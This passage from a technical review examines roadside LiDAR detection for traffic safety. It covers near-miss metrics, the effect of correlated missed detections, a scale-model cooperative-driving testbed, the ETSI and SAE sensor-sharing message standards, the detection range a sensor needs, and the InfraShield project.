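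The detector reached an AP of 89.8% for cars, 60.1% for pedestrians and 54.6% for trucks. The study gives no AP for bicycles, although its main case involves a bicycle. In a continuous stretch of validation scans, the tracks had a recall of 67% and a precision of 60%, where a match required centres no more than 1.5 m apart. Recall was 99% in the first 2,000 scans, but the detector had probably trained on many of those.

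Reviewers judged 26 pairs of road users flagged as possible near misses, in four rounds. The first ten included no real near miss, mainly because tracks had broken into pieces. In the next ten, the time-to-collision (TTC) rule also flagged road users who were almost stationary or giving way. In the last six, the main problems were unreliable box shapes and vehicles in different lanes. The reviewers confirmed one near miss, marked another as borderline and postponed a decision on a third until they had better box measurements. The team changed the software between rounds, so one in 26 is not the finished system's success rate. However, the early lists consisted mostly of errors and would have been misleading if published without review.

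### Overlapping vehicles that did not crash

Some of the false near misses come from the formulas. Shang and Li calculate TTC from the difference in position Δp and the difference in velocity Δv between the two road users:

TTC = −(Δp·Δv)/‖Δv‖²

This is the time until the two centres are closest to each other, whether or not the vehicles would touch. It falls towards zero even when two cars pass safely in opposite lanes, so the software also needs a measure of separation. It draws a circle around each road user and calculates the gap s between the circles:

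s = ‖Δp‖ − (r₁ + r₂), r = ½·√(length² + width²) + 0.3 m

A circle suits a long vehicle badly, because it extends far beyond the vehicle's sides. Two cars 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, side by side with their centres 3.6 m apart, have circles that overlap by about 1.8 m. The circles around longer vehicles overlap even more. The study lists five pairs from its final software:

| Pair | Shortest TTC | Smallest separation |
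|---|---|---|
| Truck and bicycle | 0.55 s | 0.20 m |
| Truck and truck | 0.13 s | −4.02 m |
| Car and bicycle | 0.46 s | 5.87 m |
| Car and car | 2.56 s | 12.56 m |
| Truck and car | 1.25 s | 5.01 m |

The measured distance between the two trucks was −4 m, but they did not crash. Shang and Li explain that a negative value means the vehicles' outlines overlapped, not that they touched. The car and the bicycle had a time-to-collision (TTC) of less than half a second, but their closest distance was almost 6 m. Neither distance nor TTC is enough to identify a near miss by itself.

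The team compared the software's measurements of the truck and bicycle with measurements from boxes that people had drawn:

| Measurement | Human boxes | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest TTC | 0.62 s | 0.55 s |
| Smallest separation | 0.81 m | 0.20 m |
| Smallest distance between centres | 6.47 m | 5.61 m |

The software put the moment of closest approach 0.2 s later than the human-drawn boxes did, which is good agreement. It underestimated the gap at that moment by 0.61 m, or three-quarters of the true gap. It placed the two centres 0.86 m too close together, but its slightly smaller circles appear to have offset about 0.25 m of that error. The human-drawn boxes come from the same LiDAR scans, so the comparison cannot reveal errors in the scans.

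Shang and Li also calculated TTC along the truck's direction of travel alone. It never fell below about 3.1 s, so they concluded that the bicycle had cut in from the side and that the truck had not been following too fast to stop. This distinction helps an engineer choose between a lower speed limit and a separate cycle lane. However, they measured distance from the truck's centre, which is several metres behind its front bumper, so the truck had less time than they calculated.

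A stronger track-smoothing method, which averages positions over nine scans and limits how fast a vehicle can turn, reduced the average difference between a vehicle's heading and its direction of movement from 10.5° to 2.4°. But it also changed the geometry of the truck and bicycle case so much that the team reported it separately.

When the software ran without reviewers on 16,000 scans, less than half an hour of traffic, it counted 604 near misses among 336 tracks. That is one near miss every 2.6 seconds, so most of them are unlikely to be real. Shang and Li treat the total only as a sign that conflicts recur. They also note that later events cluster in the middle of the intersection, but false near misses would probably cluster there too, because most paths cross there.

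### Signal control

Detection errors in signal control usually cause delays. Many signals give a green light only to lanes where a sensor has detected a vehicle. If a background filter deletes a car at the stop line, the driver may wait through several cycles. A false detection wastes green time on an empty lane, and a car placed one lane too far left may trigger a turn arrow when no one is waiting to turn.

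Engineers can limit the harm by having the signal give every lane a green light at regular intervals, whatever the sensor detects. Signal cabinets also normally contain a separate monitor that prevents conflicting green lights.

Detection errors are more serious when a signal uses detections to protect people, for example by holding the other approaches at red while a slow vehicle clears the intersection. If the detector misses that vehicle, the light changes at the normal time. This is no worse than an ordinary signal unless drivers have come to rely on the extra protection.

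### Driver warnings and runs of missed scans

A driver who receives a false warning can look and see that the road is clear, although repeated false alarms lead drivers to ignore the system. It is harder for a driver to notice that the system has missed a vehicle, because the system also gives no warning when the road is empty.

The danger depends on how missed scans group together. Suppose a detector misses a car in 10% of scans. If every miss were independent, the chance of missing it in ten particular scans in a row would be:

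0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

If each scan had an independent 10% chance of missing a car, the chance of ten misses in a row would be one in ten billion. At ten scans a second, a car would have to stay in view for about 35 years, on average, before this happened once. But one passing truck can hide a car for a full second and cause all ten misses. In the worst case of the freeway simulation, nearly a quarter of vehicles stayed undetectable for at least a second with one 32-beam sensor.

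A small change to the calculation shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the overall miss rate is still 10%, but after one missed scan there is a 90% chance of missing the next one as well. The chance of ten misses in a row is then:

0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.039

This is about one in 26, with the same 90% recall. Dirt on the cover or a failed beam can also cause long runs of misses.

Treating errors in successive scans as independent can make false alarms look rarer than they are. If a false box appeared at random in 1% of scans, requiring three detections in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm to one in a million. But a reflection in a window can last for many scans and would pass this test. An agency testing a warning system needs to record how long each error lasts as well as how often errors occur.

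### Vehicles that act on roadside detections

An automated vehicle may brake or proceed based on a detection that no person has checked. Most detector tests only score the detections, so they cannot show how a vehicle would respond to the errors. In a closed-loop test, the detections control real or simulated vehicles, and researchers observe what happens.

Bae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, ran such a test with small cars at the Korean research university KAIST. Their testbed, CIVAT, is a model intersection at a scale of 1:15, with a full-size LiDAR on a pole 1 m high. Some of the cars report their positions by radio, and others represent human drivers and send nothing. A roadside computer controls the speed of the connected cars:

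1. PointPillars detects the cars in each scan.
2. The software removes every box within 13.5 cm of a position that a connected car has reported.
3. It compares the remaining boxes with the last known positions of the human-driven cars, and discards any box more than 13.5 cm from all of them as false.
4. It predicts the possible paths of each human-driven car over the next 3 s, assuming the maximum speed of 0.5 m/s.
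5. It gives each connected car the highest speed at which its path stays clear, with a safety margin of 30 cm.

PointPillars reached an AP of 97.2% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 80.2% at 0.7. Its errors occurred mainly where cars were hidden, reflected few laser pulses back to the sensor or stood close together. The whole process took 32 milliseconds on average, and detection took nearly all of that time.

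In one run, four connected cars stopped to let a human-driven car through the intersection. At one point the detector drew a false box and missed a connected car. Neither error affected the traffic, because step 3 removed the false box and the missed car had reported its own position.

Bae and colleagues conclude that radio messages and roadside detection make up for each other's weaknesses. This holds for the errors in that run, but a missed human-driven car is more dangerous, and no message can replace the missing detection. Step 3 could make such a miss last longer. A car at top speed moves 13.5 cm in 0.27 s. If the detector loses a human-driven car at that speed for more than 0.27 s, the rule as described would discard the car as false when it reappears.

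The test was also easier than a real intersection. Cameras around the room measured the connected cars' positions, and at full scale the 1 m pole would be 15 m high and the safety margin would be 4.5 m, about the length of a car. The paper leaves radio delays and lost messages to future work, and it reports no collision rate over repeated runs.

The clearest demonstration on a full-size vehicle took place in Atlanta in 2025, at a ride-along event with more than 500 participants. *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages*, a 2026 summary from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes how a roadside sensor detected a pedestrian hidden behind an emergency vehicle. A roadside radio sent the detection to an automated car, which yielded smoothly before it had a direct view of the pedestrian.

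The Atlanta event used a camera, so it demonstrated the message and the car's response but not LiDAR detection. In a related simulation, sharing detections reduced pedestrian collisions by up to 98% in specific scenarios. FHWA lists tests with sensor errors, delays and lost messages as future work, so the 98% figure does not measure the benefit of a system with realistic faults.

### How messages express confidence

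A car can allow for an uncertain detection only if the message describes the uncertainty. Messages under both the European and American standards contain lists of finished detections, as in late fusion. *Demonstrations of Cooperative Perception* (2020) notes that this makes it easier for equipment from different manufacturers to work together. But the receiver cannot check a doubtful box against the original LiDAR points.

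The European message comes from the telecommunications standards body ETSI, whose *Collective Perception Service* (2023) requires senders to attach an error range, at 95% confidence, to each position, speed or heading they report. This range gives no information about objects the detector missed.

Senders can also rate each object from 0 to 15. With ETSI's default settings, the rating is the average of three scores, rounded down:

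Q = ⌊(r_c + r_d + r_a)/3⌋

The score r_c reflects the detector's recent confidence, and r_d reflects how often it has recently found the object. Both use a running average in which the newest scan counts for half. The age score r_a adds one point for every 100 milliseconds since the first detection, up to 15. Three examples show what the rating measures:

| Object | r_c | r_d | r_a | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
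| New box with 60% confidence | 9 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| Steady reflection with 90% confidence, 2 s old | 13 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Car tracked for 2 s, then missed in four scans | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

By default, a sender includes objects with a rating above 3, so all three would qualify. The reflection's rating is close to the maximum because persistent objects are rated higher, and a false object can persist. The missed car would stay above the threshold for as long as the sender's tracker kept it, even with no new detections. Receivers should therefore not treat the rating as the probability that an object exists. Roadside senders may use their own rules for choosing objects.

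The ETSI message can also describe the area a sensor covers and how confident the sender is of detecting objects there, which is more useful for blind zones. It can indicate that this confidence does not apply behind other objects. The receiver then draws lines from the sensor past the corners of each reported vehicle and treats the area behind the vehicle as potentially occupied. This method fails if the detector misses a truck that blocks the sensor's view, because the receiver then does not treat the area behind the truck as potentially occupied.

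The American equivalent is J3224, which SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022) defines for both vehicles and roadside units. *Intersection Safety via Infrastructure Sensor-Sharing* (2024), from 5GAA, an industry group of carmakers, mobile operators and chip companies, lists the confidence levels in J3224 messages. Position has 16 levels between 0.01 and 500 m, and speed has eight between 0.01 and 100 m/s. Neighbouring speed levels therefore differ by a factor of about four on average, which is too coarse to show small differences in speed error.

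J3224 permits only one message per sending interval, so a sender may have to leave out some vehicles at a busy intersection. 5GAA recommends ranking vehicles by risk, for example by time to collision (TTC). If a speed error makes the TTC too long, the sender could leave out a dangerous vehicle even though the LiDAR detected it. The European standard allows the sender to split a long list into several messages.

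Both systems use digital signatures, which prove that an authorised sender produced the message but not that the reported car exists. 5GAA's *Use Case Implementations for Sensor Data Sharing* (2023) acknowledges that its descriptions may not fully cover trust in received objects or their treatment in safety engineering.

The receiving car therefore needs its own checks. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* points out that many studies just add the received objects to those the car has detected itself. With that method, every false roadside detection becomes an obstacle for the car. Narri, Glunt and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter method for pedestrians, which represents their possible positions as sets, using geometric shapes called constrained zonotopes. It uses these sets to calculate how much to trust shared measurements that may be inconsistent with the pedestrians'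 true positions.

### How far and how accurately a sensor must detect

5GAA also works out the range a roadside sensor needs to protect drivers from a car that does not broadcast its position. In its main example, both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The driver who receives the warning takes 2.4 s to react and 5 s to stop, and the detection is 0.2 s old, the maximum age under J3224. With a 20% allowance for errors, the other car travels:

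20 × (2.4 + 5 + 0.2) × 1.2 = 182.4 m

A sensor on the far side of a very wide intersection needs another 34.4 m of range, for a total of 216.8 m. A range of 96.8 m is enough if the driver only needs time to start reacting. At a smaller intersection with two lanes in each direction and a speed of 10 m/s, the range needed for a full stop falls to 74 m.

The tests in Chengdu ended at 80 m, and VPMambaNet's AP was only about 51% beyond 50 m on its roadside dataset. A single LiDAR may be adequate for slow traffic at a small intersection, but the evidence does not support relying on one when a vehicle must stop from 72 km/h. An approach road with fast traffic would probably need a second sensor farther up the road.

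5GAA asks for a position error of no more than 1.8 m, half a lane width, at 95% confidence. Many roadside systems could meet this for the vehicles they detect. But a sideways error of 1.8 m would make a car in the middle of its lane appear on the lane line, and the receiver could not tell which lane it was in. 5GAA's worked requirements also set no limit on missed vehicles or the length of gaps in detection. An agency would have to add both limits before using the system for warnings.

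### Current projects

The New York site has a computer that stores and prepares the LiDAR data, and a movable camera for checking detections. Li and colleagues present the site as a tool for reviewing recorded traffic, with people checking the results. This use is cautious because a reviewer can reject a false near miss before it affects anyone.

A newer federal project aims to act on detections immediately. UCLA's *Stopping road collisions before they happen* (December 1, 2026) reports that the university has a three-year, $5.7 million contract from the Federal Highway Administration to build a prototype called InfraShield. It will use cameras, radar and other sensors to predict how road users will move. The announcement does not mention LiDAR by name.

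InfraShield could warn people through roadside lights or sounds, mobile devices and connected vehicles. In an emergency, it could also adjust traffic signals to give people more time to clear the intersection. The team will test it first on a closed course in Northern California and then at real intersections.

UCLA aims to reduce collisions by 10% to 25%, which will be hard to verify from crash records. If crashes occur at random and researchers compare equal periods before and after installation, a 10% drop would exceed twice the normal random variation only if the first period had about 760 crashes. A 25% drop would require about 110. A few test intersections are unlikely to have that many, so the team may have to rely partly on near misses, which it would then need to check against an independent record.
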